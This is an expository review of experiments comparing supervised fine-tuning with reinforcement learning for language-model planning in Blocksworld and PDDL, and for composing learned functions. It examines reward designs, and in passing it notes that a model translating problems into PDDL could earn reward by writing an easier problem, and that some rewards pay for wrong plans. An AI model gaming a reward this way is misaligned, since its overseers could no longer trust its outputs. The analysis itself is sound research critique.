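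## Writing plans for Blocksworld and other formal domains

In the graph experiments, one token stood for a whole arrangement of blocks. An ordinary language model instead reads a description of the problem, in English or PDDL, and writes a list of actions. Several teams have fine-tuned models on this task with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL. RL beat SFT by about 4 percentage points in one experiment and by about 60 in another. Much of that difference probably comes from what the supervised examples contained, how the reward treated failed plans, and which problems each method trained on.

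### Plans longer than the training examples

The team behind *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, at the University of Melbourne, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training problems came from eight domains, including Blocksworld, package delivery and sandwich making, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. Besides testing on new problems of the same lengths, the team set three out-of-distribution tests:

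- plans of 17 to 32 actions in the same eight domains
- two domains absent from training, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and a storage problem
- two familiar domains with misleading new words, so that "unstack" became "feast" and a clear block became a "province"

A plan counted as executable if all its actions were legal, and as valid if it also reached the goal. The table gives averages across domains after SFT and after the RL that followed.

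| Test | Valid, SFT | Executable, SFT | Valid, then RL | Executable, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lengths | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 17 to 32 actions | 34.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 51.3% |
| Unseen domains | 0% | 20.1% | 12.5% | 23.0% |
| Renamed domains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell from 99.3% on short plans to 34.8% on long ones, and small errors adding up over more actions cannot explain the drop. Even if every short test plan had only 3 actions and every long one had 32, the same accuracy per action would give 93% on the long plans. Blocksworld had the lowest accuracy on long plans, at 13.5%, down from 98.5% on short ones. Sandwich making had the highest, at 66%, and the typical mistake there was to leave out some of the children when a problem had more of them than the training problems did. Long plans usually come from bigger problems, so the test changes the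 number of objects as well as the number of actions.

To test how much of the difficulty came from plan length, the team supplied the first 15 correct actions and asked the model to finish the plan, so that the part left to write was about as long as the plans in training. The model that gained most had been trained to restate the goal, count the remaining steps and write out each action's preconditions and effects. Its rate of valid plans on long problems rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, still well below its 98.7% on problems of familiar length. Something other than plan length must account for the remaining gap, and the team points to the model's difficulty in working out the current state from a list of 15 past actions.

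Executable plans were much easier to teach than plans that reached the goal. Shuffling the sentences in the training problems raised the share of executable plans in the unseen domains from 20.1% to 75.5%. Adding written preconditions and effects raised it to 100%, but none of those plans reached the goal.

### Partial credit for matching a reference plan

A reward of 0 or 1 gives no information about the many long plans that go wrong, so the Melbourne team added partial credit. A valid plan earns 1. An invalid plan earns a fraction based on the longest unbroken run of actions that it shares with a reference plan:

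$$R(P_g, P_r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_g \text{ is valid} \\[4pt] \dfrac{|\text{LCCS}(P_g, P_r)|}{|P_r|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P_g$ is the generated plan, $P_r$ is the reference plan, and LCCS stands for "longest contiguous common subsequence". In the team's example, the reference is A, B, C, D, E, F, G and the model writes A, B, B, C, E, F, G. The shared runs are A–B, B–C and E–F–G. The longest contains three of the reference's seven actions, so the reward is 3/7, or about 0.43.

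This reward is dense but only loosely tied to how good a plan is. The shared run can start anywhere, so a plan with an illegal first action followed by the last six reference actions earns 6/7, even though it can't be carried out. The reward also depends on the order of actions in the reference plan. Suppose that plan builds one four-action tower and then another. A model that builds them in the opposite order and gets the last action wrong earns 4/8, because its longest shared run has four actions. If it had followed the reference order and made the same mistake, it would have earned 7/8. The team acknowledges the bias towards a single reference plan and suggests comparing attempts with several.

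For the RL stage, the team trained on 10% of the long test problems and tested on the other 90%. A control model received further SFT on the same 10%. Validity on the other 90% was 34.8% before either treatment, 37.7% after more SFT and 41.5% after RL. Since both models had by then trained on long plans, this compares how well the two methods learn from a few long examples. It no longer tests whether a model trained only on short plans can write long ones.

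The gap between the methods is 3.8 points. If the test used 200 problems in each of the eight domains, less the 10% set aside for training, it had about 1,440 problems, and the gap is roughly twice the standard error from sampling alone. Variation between training runs would add to that error. RL is probably ahead, but not by much. It also had extra information, because the plan checker could accept valid plans that differed from the reference. The main results include no run with a plain 0-or-1 reward, so they do not show whether partial credit helped. The starting model already solved about a third of the long problems, so a plain reward would not have been too sparse to learn from.

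The rise from 0% to 12.5% on unseen domains is more surprising, because neither domain appeared in any training stage, but the control is weak. The SFT comparison covers only the long problems, and one purely supervised variant, trained to restate the goal and count the remaining steps, had already solved 5.5% of the unseen problems. RL did not help on the renamed domains. Before RL, the model typically ignored the new words and wrote actions for ordinary Blocksworld, even when given the correct first action.

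The team's figures for executability on long plans are slightly inconsistent. In the text, RL raises it from 42.3% to 53.6%, a stated gain of 9.0 points. The second figure is 51.3% in the results table, which matches that gain. The 53.6% comes from the next row, for a model that had also trained on correcting its own mistakes.

### A plan checker as the reward

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model and more supervised data, fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 examples from ten planning competition domains, with the problems written in PDDL. After three passes through the data, the model solved 82.9% of new problems from those domains. It solved none of 500 problems from two unseen domains, one about rovers and one about a briefcase.

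The RL run used GRPO, with rewards from VAL, the standard program for checking PDDL plans. Starting RL from the untrained model produced almost no rewards, so the run started from a model with one epoch of SFT, which solved 51.9% of the problems. Half an epoch of RL raised this to 80.1%, compared with 75.2% after two epochs of SFT alone. Performance then stopped improving, and the final table gives 78.1%. RL therefore reached its plateau in about half as many epochs as SFT, but each epoch took roughly five times as long, so RL saved no time. The RL-trained model also scored 0% on both unseen domains.

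The RL model wrote its plans in a compact format without timestamps or brackets, so comparing it with SFT in the same format is fairer than the headline comparison. Three epochs of SFT in that format reached 72.2%, about 6 points below RL. RL's whole advantage comes from Blocksworld, where it scored 92% and the SFT model scored 4%. Over the other nine domains, SFT averages 79.8% and RL 76.6%.

The Blocksworld figure is hard to interpret because the ordinary SFT model scored 96%, 50% and 90% after its first, second and third epochs. Belcamino and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and swings that large suggest that a single bad score could be partly due to chance. RL raised the score in a satellite domain from 16% to 34% but cut it in a parking domain from 62% to 14%.

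The reward scale has a flaw that GRPO makes worse:

| Result of the plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid and reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Every action legal, goal not reached | +0.1 |
| Text that the checker cannot parse, or another failure | 0 |
| An action whose preconditions do not hold | −0.1 |

A plan with nineteen correct actions and one illegal one scores −0.1, while an unreadable answer scores 0. The standard GRPO formula magnifies this small difference because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Belcamino and colleagues sampled three attempts per problem. If one attempt makes an illegal move and the other two are unreadable, the advantages are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. Training then pushes the model towards the unreadable answers, with the same combined strength as it would push towards a correct plan in a group with rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The supervised warm start probably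 limited the damage, since a model that already writes well-formed plans rarely produces unreadable ones.

The +0.1 for a legal plan that misses the goal creates a different incentive, because a short legal plan earns more than a longer one that makes an illegal move near the end. On the unseen domains, the model typically failed by making legal moves that looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The supervised models failed in the same way, so the reward did not cause this, but it did little to discourage it.

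Groups of three attempts are also small. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 73% of such groups contain no correct plan, and the model can learn only from differences among the failed plans. The published settings also list a "top-k" of 1, which would normally mean that the model always picks its most likely next token. All three attempts would then be identical, and the model could not learn anything. Since it did learn, the entry is probably a mistake or a different convention for switching the setting off.

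It is unclear why RL helped on unseen domains in the Melbourne study but not in Belcamino and colleagues' study, which used a model about a quarter of the size, PDDL instead of English, different unseen domains and a different reward. Belcamino and colleagues also reused the problems from the supervised stage for RL, while the Melbourne model was trained on longer problems that it had mostly failed before.

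### Larger gains from RL

The widest margin for RL comes from Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 100 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench and tested it on 500 others. (They call their basic RL method "RFT", for reinforcement fine-tuning, which is unrelated to rejection fine-tuning.) The same starting model gave these results:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
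| None | 31.2% |
| SFT on reference plans | 14.2% |
| DPO on the model's own attempts | 51.4% |
| GRPO | 73.8% |
| PPO | 78.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model worse. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to the reference answers, which contain only the final plan. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and training on plans alone teaches it to skip that step. The researchers also attribute the drop to having only one reference plan per problem, which the model may memorise.

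Much of the 60-point gap between SFT and GRPO may therefore come from the missing reasoning, so DPO is a better comparison. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect attempts by the starting model, sorted by a checker, so they resembled the model's normal output. DPO gained 20 points over the starting model, nearly half of what GRPO gained. The remaining 22-point difference is among the stronger pieces of evidence for RL on this task, though GRPO also had much more data. It generated 76,800 attempts over 150 training steps, or 768 for each training problem, while DPO used a fixed set of at most a few thousand pairs. DPO's score began to fall when the set reached 3,200 pairs, which Qi and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the starting model's attempts. Online rejection fine-tuning would have helped separate the value of fresh attempts from the rest of the RL method, but the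 comparison does not include it.

The studies differ even more in the amount of supervised data. The SFT model in the Melbourne study was trained on 4,000 problems per domain and solved 98.5% of Blocksworld problems with plans of 3 to 16 actions. PlanBench's problems also need at most 16 actions, though the test sets differ. SFT with plenty of examples evidently does very well on small Blocksworld problems, and RL looks much better than SFT mainly when examples are few and contain no reasoning.

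CARL's own contribution is a bonus added to the reward. For each attempt, the method measures how much the model's probabilities change when the constraints, such as the rules for moving blocks, are removed from the prompt. The bonus is zero if the model would have been just as likely to write the plan without the constraints, and it grows the more the plan depends on them. With a weight of 0.001, the bonus raised GRPO's score from 73.8% to 77.2%. Doubling the number of attempts instead gave 75.0% and took far more computing time.

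The bonus does not depend on whether the plan works, so a model could earn it with wrong plans that merely react strongly to the rules. When the bonus was given ten times the weight, accuracy fell far below that of plain GRPO. The bonus is most useful when the model never earns the ordinary reward. Plain GRPO failed on Qwen3-1.7B, the model that Belcamino and colleagues had to warm up with SFT, because no attempt ever succeeded. With the bonus, the model gradually learned to plan.

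Neither version of the training helped with other kinds of task. Qi and colleagues tested the Blocksworld-trained models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The original Qwen3-8B completed 21.9% of the chores, the GRPO model 18.8%, and the model trained with the bonus 21.1%.

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report steadier but smaller gains. They added safety rules to four domains, such as requiring certain blocks to be in place before others, and used a classical planner to solve the problems. They trained models with SFT on 500 problems per domain, then with GRPO on another 500. They prompted the models to give only the plan. On 50 test problems per domain, Qwen3-14B averaged 87% after SFT and 95.5% after GRPO, while Llama-8B went from 72% to 85.5%. The largest gain was in Blocksworld, where Llama-8B rose from 50% to 78%.

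By the second stage, though, the models had seen twice as many problems. The main results don't include a model that used the second 500 for more SFT, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from RL. Fan and colleagues tested on the same four domains they used for training, so although they describe generalisation across domains, their result doesn't conflict with the zeros Belcamino and colleagues reported. Qwen3-14B was trained only on PDDL, but it still solved 84% of the problems when they were written in English.

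Their reward avoids the flaw in the previous scale. It puts unreadable output at the bottom, followed by plans that break a safety rule, plans with an illegal action, legal plans that miss the goal, and finally successful plans. Partial credit depends on how far the plan got:

| Failed plan | *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* | Belcamino and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 0 if no action matches | 0 | Lowest reward |
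| Illegal action | Longest shared run ÷ reference length | −0.1 | Higher the later it occurs |
| Legal, goal missed | Longest shared run ÷ reference length | +0.1 | Higher the more of the goal is met |

If the reference plan has ten steps, an illegal action at step 8 places the attempt 80% of the way through the range for that kind of failure, and one at step 2 places it 20% of the way. Fan and colleagues divide by the reference length because dividing by the attempt's own length would let the model raise its score by writing shorter plans. Their version of GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread, so small differences in reward stay small. The same training run also used curriculum learning, which moves from easy problems to hard ones, so the main experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the reward alone.

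### Supervised training on failed attempts

Supervised training can also use RL's usual advantages, which are new attempts by the model and a checker's results on them. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) used both without a policy gradient in *Search, Fail, Recover*. They first trained Qwen3-4B on correct Blocksworld plans. The model then tried to continue those plans from various points, first near the end and later closer to the beginning, while a checker marked each continuation. They turned the results into new supervised examples. The target was the next correct action if the attempt had succeeded, and otherwise an instruction to backtrack that named the step to return to and gave a reason.

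The training problems needed at most 16 actions, while the test included plans of up to 42. The model trained only on correct plans solved 29.4% of the test problems, and the one trained on branches it had explored itself solved 50.4%. The abstract reports a gain of 13 points, but the results table shows 21.

Learning to recover from mistakes explains only part of this. Of the nearly 700 problems that only the new model solved, backtracking helped with just over 11%. For the rest, the extra training seems to have improved the model's forward moves. The study has no RL run, and its test includes many problems of familiar length, so the 50.4% can't be compared directly with the Melbourne team's 41.5%. The result does show that supervised training can improve a model a lot by using its own attempts, once a checker has labelled them.

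### Frontier models on PlanBench and harder tests

PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of them and DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.2%. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The same companies' ordinary chat models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, solved 42.4% and 44.8%.

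DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, largely through RL, so the pair is close to a before-and-after comparison at large scale. The comparison is not controlled, because R1's training also included supervised stages and R1 writes far more text on each problem.

Some high PlanBench scores come from systems in which the language model does not write the plan. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate English problems into PDDL, which a classical planner then solves. They report 98% on Blocksworld and 71% on its renamed version. Using a planner makes renaming less of an obstacle, but the model can earn reward by writing an easier problem than the one it was given.

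In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a harder test of 360 new problems in eight domains, with Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks. The models received the PDDL files and had no access to tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a later revision, solved 245 problems. The best classical planner solved 234, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, DeepSeek-R1 157, GPT-4.1 20 and GPT-3.5 none. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 48 Blocksworld problems that classical planners usually failed to solve within five minutes, and it solved all of them.

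The contrast with the small fine-tuned models is greatest on renamed problems. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the 360 problems, while GPT-5 dropped to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 to 93. Gemini may have done better partly because it recognized some domains. Its written reasoning often identified Blocksworld and three others from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names.

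Reasoning models also need a lot of text to solve renamed problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that successful solutions to renamed Blocksworld puzzles by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, typically take 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. The Melbourne model that scored 0% on renamed problems after RL wrote only a list of actions, so it could not work out in writing what the unfamiliar words meant.

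## Combining learned functions: evidence that reinforcement learning adds new combinations

A fine-tuned model may write better Blocksworld plans because it knows the individual moves better or because it chains them better, and its score does not distinguish between the two. Several teams have separated these explanations by teaching a model each basic operation alone, then training it on problems that need several in a row. These problems usually state which operations to apply and in what order, so the model only has to carry out the sequence, not find it. This is only part of planning, but it is a necessary part, because a planner has to work out the state that each step leaves for the next.

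### String functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 short functions that change a string of letters. They gave the functions names such as `func_2` and `func_14`, which reveal nothing about what they do, so a model cannot know them from its general training. A problem of depth 3 nests three functions, and the innermost acts first. This is how `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))` works out:

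| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `func_2` | Removes the vowels | htk |
| `func_14` | Doubles every letter | hhttkk |
| `func_10` | Makes letters alternately lower and upper case | hHtTkK |

The first two rows alone make a problem of depth 2. The order of the functions matters, because swapping the last two would change the answer to "hhTTkk".

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, in two stages. In the first, the model saw the code of a single function and an input, and wrote out its reasoning and the output. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The code never appeared again, so the model had to remember what each function did.

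The second stage hid the code and used either single or nested functions. Yuan and colleagues split the 25 functions into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other. The models never practised nesting the test functions, so they could not pass by memorising pairs. Starting from the same first-stage model, the researchers compared RL on single functions, RL on pairs, and six rounds of rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on pairs. RL used a variant of GRPO that skips any problem on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail. The reward was 1 for the correct output string and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

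| Functions nested | RL on single functions | RL on pairs | RFT on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 25% | 64% | 15% |
| 3 | Near 0% | 27% | At most 2.6% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on nested functions. RL on pairs improved accuracy on chains longer than any in its training, from 1% to about 15% at depth 4 and by a small amount at depth 5. The test had 256 problems at each depth, so sampling error is about 3 points at most, far less than the gain at depth 4.

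Accuracy still falls as more functions are chained. If errors were independent, 64% on pairs would mean 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% at depth 3 and 41% at depth 4. The measured accuracies are about half of that or less. Part of the decline may come from string length, because some functions double or repeat the text and give later functions longer inputs than the 3 to 10 letters of the first stage.

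RL on pairs changed the kinds of mistakes the models made as well as their scores. Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to depth-3 problems. After the first stage, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and over 35% misread it, and neither RFT on pairs nor RL on single functions changed this much. After RL on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting. About 28% were correct, and 55% followed the right structure but got a function wrong. On the "htoek" problem, an RFT model only switched the case and answered "hToEk". The model with RL on single functions left out the doubling and answered "hTk". The model with RL on pairs got it right, but it first doubled the letters of the original string, including the vowels, and repeated itself a good deal before correcting this.

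Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k. At depth 5, a model trained by RL on a mix of single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. They take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, but the gap can also widen when RL only makes answers the model could already produce more likely. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and RL makes the same answer ten times as likely, the gap is 0.09 points with one attempt and 54 points with 1,024. The measurements do show that the first-stage model rarely solved the depth-5 problems even with 1,024 attempts, which for most practical purposes is the same as being unable to solve them.

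The benefit carried over to the number game Countdown. A model that had learned the basics through supervised training roughly doubled its accuracy on three-number problems after reinforcement learning on string tasks alone.

RFT did surprisingly poorly on pairs, even though it had plenty of attempts. If each round followed the recipe of the first stage, the model made about 500,000 attempts per round, while only about 150,000 counted in the whole RL run. In the graph experiments, Wang and colleagues proved an equivalence by which plain policy gradient has no built-in advantage over online RFT, so the gap must come from something their theorem leaves out. Two obvious candidates are that RL sampled new attempts at every step instead of once a round, and that it gave failed attempts a negative weight.

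### Why rejection fine-tuning stalls

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, in a setting where a program could check every step the model wrote. An earlier version, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

The model was a small transformer trained from scratch on an invented grammar with 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more strings. In one version, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. The model was pretrained on random chains of single replacements, in both directions. In the second phase, it received a string grown from a single letter and had to shrink it back to that letter. For example, *ndiq* shrinks to *a* in three steps: *ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*.

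The reward was 1 if the output had the right format, each line picked up where the previous one ended, and the last line was the right letter. Nothing checked whether the replacements obeyed the grammar. Answers could not exceed 256 tokens, and the harder test problems were too long to solve within that limit by single replacements. A model could solve them only by doing more in each line, legitimately or not:

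| Kind of step | Example | Why it does or does not follow from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | qs → a | It is a rule of the grammar |
| Macro | qiq → a | Combines iq → s and then qs → a |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Applies nd → q and iq → s at once |
| Spurious | qi → a | No sequence of rules leads there |

The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model solved problems from those groups with 16 attempts at each. RFT used the same problems, number of attempts per problem, optimiser and KL penalty. It improved faster than RL at first, then levelled off while RL kept improving. RL's lead was largest on the hardest problems.

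Early in RL training, the written steps in successful answers were mostly primitive steps, which RL made more reliable. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later and grew steadily. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000, but by the end it mostly reused macros it had already found. The model trained with RFT found fewer macros and reused them less.

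RFT did not suffer from a lack of experiments. It produced plenty of steps outside the original rules, but most of them were spurious, and the share stayed high throughout. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace this to the way the two methods treat a successful answer that contains a bad step. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and that some kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the step up or down according to the sign of

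$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

The experiments used groups of four attempts. Suppose two attempts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one of them and in both failures. The step's share among successes minus its share among failures is $\tfrac12 - 1 = -\tfrac12$, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT trains on both successes in full, including the spurious step. This calculation is Bay and Yearick's formula applied to a single step instead of a whole answer.

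Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited attempts, RFT and the policy gradient would push the model in the same direction, so the difference between them would disappear. In practice, failed attempts are useful because each update uses only a few samples, and a correct answer is weak evidence that every step in it was good.

The same problem could arise in the string task. One of its functions removes adjacent repeated letters, so it does nothing to a string that has none. An answer that ignores this function is often still correct, and RFT will train on it. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, so it is only a possible explanation for their result.

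Abdulsalam and colleagues ask how much of this Llama had already learned in pretraining in the string experiments, since a large pretrained model may have seen nested functions many times. With their own model, they could change the pretraining. When the random chains contained few shrinking steps, RL never produced many macros or parallel steps. With more shrinking steps, these appeared earlier and in larger numbers. A control model saw as many shrinking steps as one of the successful models, but they were scattered, so fewer came directly after one another. It did about as badly as a model that saw far fewer. RL apparently needs a starting model that has seen the basic steps in sequence, if only in short runs.

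The token limit shapes these findings because it rules out ordinary step-by-step solutions on the hard problems, so the experiment rewards compression above all. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them step by step, although it was not very good at that either. It failed on more than a third of the easiest group even with 1,024 attempts at each problem.

Each macro in this grammar is also a fixed string, so a model could memorise it. To check for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. Supervised training first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers under a limit of 128 tokens. The supervised model rarely solved problems that exceeded the limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16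 attempts each, and every step in those solutions was valid.

Two of the model's shortcuts were necessary during training, such as reducing "X xor (Y xor Y)" to X. It applied both correctly all 42 times they came up in the test, with different variables each time. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" in 7 of 9 cases, though training had never required that shortcut. It reduced "(X and Y) or X" to X in none of 11 cases. The first three shortcuts all remove a part that is always true or always false, and the fourth works differently. RL had taught the model a reusable operation that extended to closely related shortcuts but not much further. This test did not include an RFT run, so the evidence that RL beats RFT comes only from the small model.

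### Teaching the parts first

In both the string and grammar experiments, the model had its basic skills before RL. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) removed those skills one at a time in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*.

The experiment used generated biographies of fictional people, covering 39 relations such as spouse, boss and occupation. The model had to memorise some of the facts during training, while others appeared only in the prompt. A typical question asked for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt named the editor, and the model had to recall who the partner was and what that person did. Each question combined two to five relations, and the training answers spelled out each step.

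The main model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The two atomic skills were answering from memory and answering from the prompt, and the composed task needed both in one question. The test had three parts: relation paths from training with different people, new combinations of familiar relations, and paths with a relation that no training question used. All scores below are for composed questions.

| Training | Seen paths | New combinations | Unseen relations |
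|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| SFT on composed questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| SFT on all three kinds of question | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |
| SFT on the two skills, then RL on the same skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| SFT on the two skills, then RL on composed questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |

Direct supervised training on the composed task does very well on familiar paths, but accuracy falls sharply on unseen relations. The reported figure is 18.4%, though an appendix gives 7.8% for what looks like the same model and test. RL on composed questions, after supervised training on both skills, more than doubled the starting model's accuracy on every part of the test.

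The order of training also mattered. A model that began with composed questions and was then trained with RL on more of them averaged 31.5% on unseen relations over three runs. A model that began with the two separate skills averaged 48.8% after the same RL. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well after RL. Models that had seen a small number of composed questions did not generalise well either, even though they started RL with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills.

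The table also includes results that fit poorly with the idea that RL is what adds new combinations. On new combinations of familiar relations, supervised training on composed questions scored 76.3%, better than any RL model. It used about 181,000 composed questions, while the RL run in the table used 12,800, so RL needed far less composed data. But the mixed supervised model in the third row slightly beat RL on new combinations and trailed it by under 8 points on unseen relations. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a mixture is unrealistic because good composed examples are hard to collect. That is a fair practical point, but it concerns that difficulty more than the limits of direct training.

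A repeat with Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results. The model that learned the separate skills first scored 36.9% on unseen relations after RL, against 17.1% for the model that began with composed questions. On new combinations it scored lower, at 58.8% against 71.5%. RL's consistent advantage in this study is therefore on relations that no question had covered, and it depends on the model having both skills beforehand.

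The change in errors suggests that RL improved how the model handles the chain. Before RL, the model with both skills usually went wrong near the start of the chain, and 86% of its errors came from facts in the prompt. After RL, its errors came on average about 72% of the way along, and 70% of them were failures to recall a memorised fact. With the string functions, RL also fixed the handling of the chain, and the remaining mistakes were mostly in the basic operations.

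### When RL only reorders the answers

Many people would set up a comparison using models that started with composed questions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, such a model's pass@k caught up with that of its RL-trained version by 32 attempts. RL had made correct answers more likely on the first try but added few that the model could not already reach. When the model had instead learned the two skills separately, a gap remained even at 512 attempts.

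In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found the same pattern on four older benchmarks. In SCAN, a model translates commands into actions, such as "jump twice and turn left" into JUMP JUMP LTURN. In the other three, it translates English sentences or questions into formal expressions or database queries. RL from scratch was unstable, so Fu and Liu first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on each benchmark's own training examples, then applied GRPO with two different rewards.

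The binary reward was 1 for an exact match. The composite reward gave partial credit for using the right basic actions (weight 0.1) and for the right pattern of repeats and changes (weight 0.2). In the SCAN example, the wrong answer LTURN LTURN JUMP earns the full 0.3 by the published formula, the same as the correct answer, because it uses the right two actions and has the right pattern, one action twice and then another. An overview diagram of the method also includes the exact-match reward, which would give the correct answer a higher score if training added it.

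| Test | Model | SFT | GRPO, binary reward | GRPO, composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | Llama | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | Qwen | 18.4% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| CFQ, hardest split | Llama | 77.4% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| CFQ, hardest split | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

RL beat SFT on every benchmark, though usually by only a few points. Neither reward was consistently better, since the composite reward helped Llama with longer outputs but did slightly worse than the binary (right-or-wrong) reward for Qwen. The binary reward was enough, probably because the supervised model already succeeded often enough that most groups of eight attempts contained a success.

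The gain from RL almost disappears when the models get more attempts. On the SCAN length test, the SFT model scored 11.0% with one attempt and 23.8% with ten. After GRPO with the composite reward, it scored 23.9% and 24.4%. On the hardest CFQ split, the ten-attempt scores were also within half a point of each other. RL let the model solve on its first try what the supervised model could solve within ten, but hardly extended the range of problems it could solve. Fu and Liu also found that the supervised model's wrong answers contained more of the three-token sequences that were common in training, which suggests that SFT had made the model rely on familiar phrases and RL reduced that reliance.

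Fu and Liu's models look like Cheng and colleagues' composed-first models. The supervised stage had already trained them on combinations, so they produced many nearly correct answers for RL to sort. Fu and Liu had no model that first learned the basic actions separately, so they could not test whether that would have changed the outcome.

### Problems that require a combination

Where RL added new combinations, the model had the basic skills before RL began and could earn the reward only by combining them. Experiments that lacked one of these conditions show that both matter. In Cheng and colleagues' study, models that lacked a skill did not generalise. RL on single functions did not improve performance on nested ones, and in the biography experiment, RL on the two skills separately left accuracy on composed questions at about 28%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some studies found no new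 combinations because their training problems did not require any.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second condition directly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and operations on data structures, such as lists and search trees. A single-operation problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem would then delete position 0, leaving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model has to track the list correctly through every operation. Both kinds of RL run had the same number of training steps and a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer.

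RL on single operations improved performance on those operations but barely helped with sequences. RL on sequences of 5 to 10 operations improved both, and the gains extended to sequences of up to 30. The difference was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, because the model then has to switch between skills. It was largest on a task that requires combining several partial results at the end. Every model handled the single steps of that task almost perfectly, but the one trained on single steps soon fell close to zero on the whole task. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern on mixed sequences.

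He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. If a model errs at rate $\epsilon$ on single operations, its failure rate on a chain of $T$ operations is at most

$$C_T\,\epsilon, \qquad C_T \ge T$$

where $C_T$ measures how badly the single-operation problems cover the situations that arise within a chain. With an error rate of 1% and 30 operations, the bound is 30% even with ideal coverage. It rises if chains lead to states that are rare in single-operation training, such as the odd lists left behind by a series of deletions. When several operations are available at once, as in the task with partial results, single-operation training never shows such a situation, and perfect accuracy on single operations guarantees nothing. Going the other way is easier, since the first step of every chain is itself a single operation. If an early mistake always ruins the answer, a model that solves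 most chains must get most first steps right.

In the same study, models trained with SFT on sequences did well at the lengths they had trained on but much worse on longer ones, while RL held up better. Missing reasoning, which spoiled some of the Blocksworld comparisons, can't explain this gap, because the supervised examples contained full worked solutions written by a program from a template. But RL on composed tasks brought only modest gains on problems that needed skills absent from training, such as trees with several dimensions.

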